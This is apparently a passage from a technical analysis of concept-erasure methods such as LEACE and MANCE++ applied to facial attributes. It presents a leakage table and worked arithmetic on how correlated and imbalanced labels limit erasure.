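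Lipstick accuracy before erasure was probably at least 90%, because a probe reached 40 points above a chance level of at least 50% even after LEACE. If the rarer sex made up only 38% of the photographs, full independence from Male would limit lipstick accuracy over all of them to about 70%, a drop of at least 20 points. If the sexes were equally common, the limit would be 61%, a drop of at least 29 points. The damage limits apply to the average over five controls, so the loss on lipstick alone would lower that average by about 4 points in the first case and 6 in the second. Complete erasure of Male is therefore impossible within the 1-point and 3-point limits, and also within the 5-point limit if the sexes are nearly balanced.

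The calculation assumes that the correlation measured on the training photographs also holds for the test photographs, and that the other four controls do not improve. It leaves out sampling error, which is considerable because each test used only 300 photographs.

These are the reported leakages with strongly correlated controls, where each of the two labels is a control for the other. A dash means the eraser exceeded the limit.

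| Erased label | Limit | LEACE | INLP | IGBP | Obliviator | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1 point | 37.3 | 36.3 | 37.0 | – | – |
| Male | 3 points | 37.3 | 36.3 | 34.0 | – | 37.3 |
| Male | 5 points | 37.3 | 36.3 | 33.0 | – | 37.3 |
| Wearing_Lipstick | 1 point | – | 39.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| Wearing_Lipstick | 3 points | 40.0 | 39.0 | 31.3 | – | 35.0 |
| Wearing_Lipstick | 5 points | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.0 | – | 28.7 |

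No run comes close to chance, so the experiment does not contradict the theorem. With weakly correlated controls, however, both MANCE++ and Obliviator reduced the leakage for Male to 0.0 at the 1-point limit. The theorem allows this because lipstick was not one of those controls. MANCE++ does not use the control labels, so if the researchers scored the same sequence of steps with both sets of controls, the step that reached 0.0 must have lowered average accuracy on the correlated controls by more than 5 points. Reporting the accuracy on lipstick at that step would make this a much stronger check. If it were well above 70%, the probe for Male must have missed some remaining information about Male.

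Other attributes follow the same pattern. At the 5-point limit with strongly correlated controls, MANCE++ left 13 to 37 points of leakage for Attractive, Heavy_Makeup, Male and Wearing_Lipstick, and exceeded the limit for Smiling and High_Cheekbones. With weakly correlated controls, it brought all six attributes to within 0.3 points of chance at the 3-point limit.

A leakage of zero is much weaker evidence of erasure when the labels are imbalanced. MANCE++ reports 0.0 for No_Beard at the 1-point limit, even though the controls included Male, which has a correlation of 0.52 with it. Suppose that 40% of the people in a dataset are men, that 40% of the men have beards and that none of the women do. The correlation is then 0.53, and always guessing "no beard" is right 84% of the time. An adversary who learns a person's sex cannot improve on that accuracy, because most men have no beard either.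 The leakage is therefore zero, even though 100% of the people with beards are men, compared with 29% of those without, which gives a total variation distance of 0.71. Reporting the AUC as well would expose this dependence, since an adversary who ranked people by sex alone would reach 0.86.
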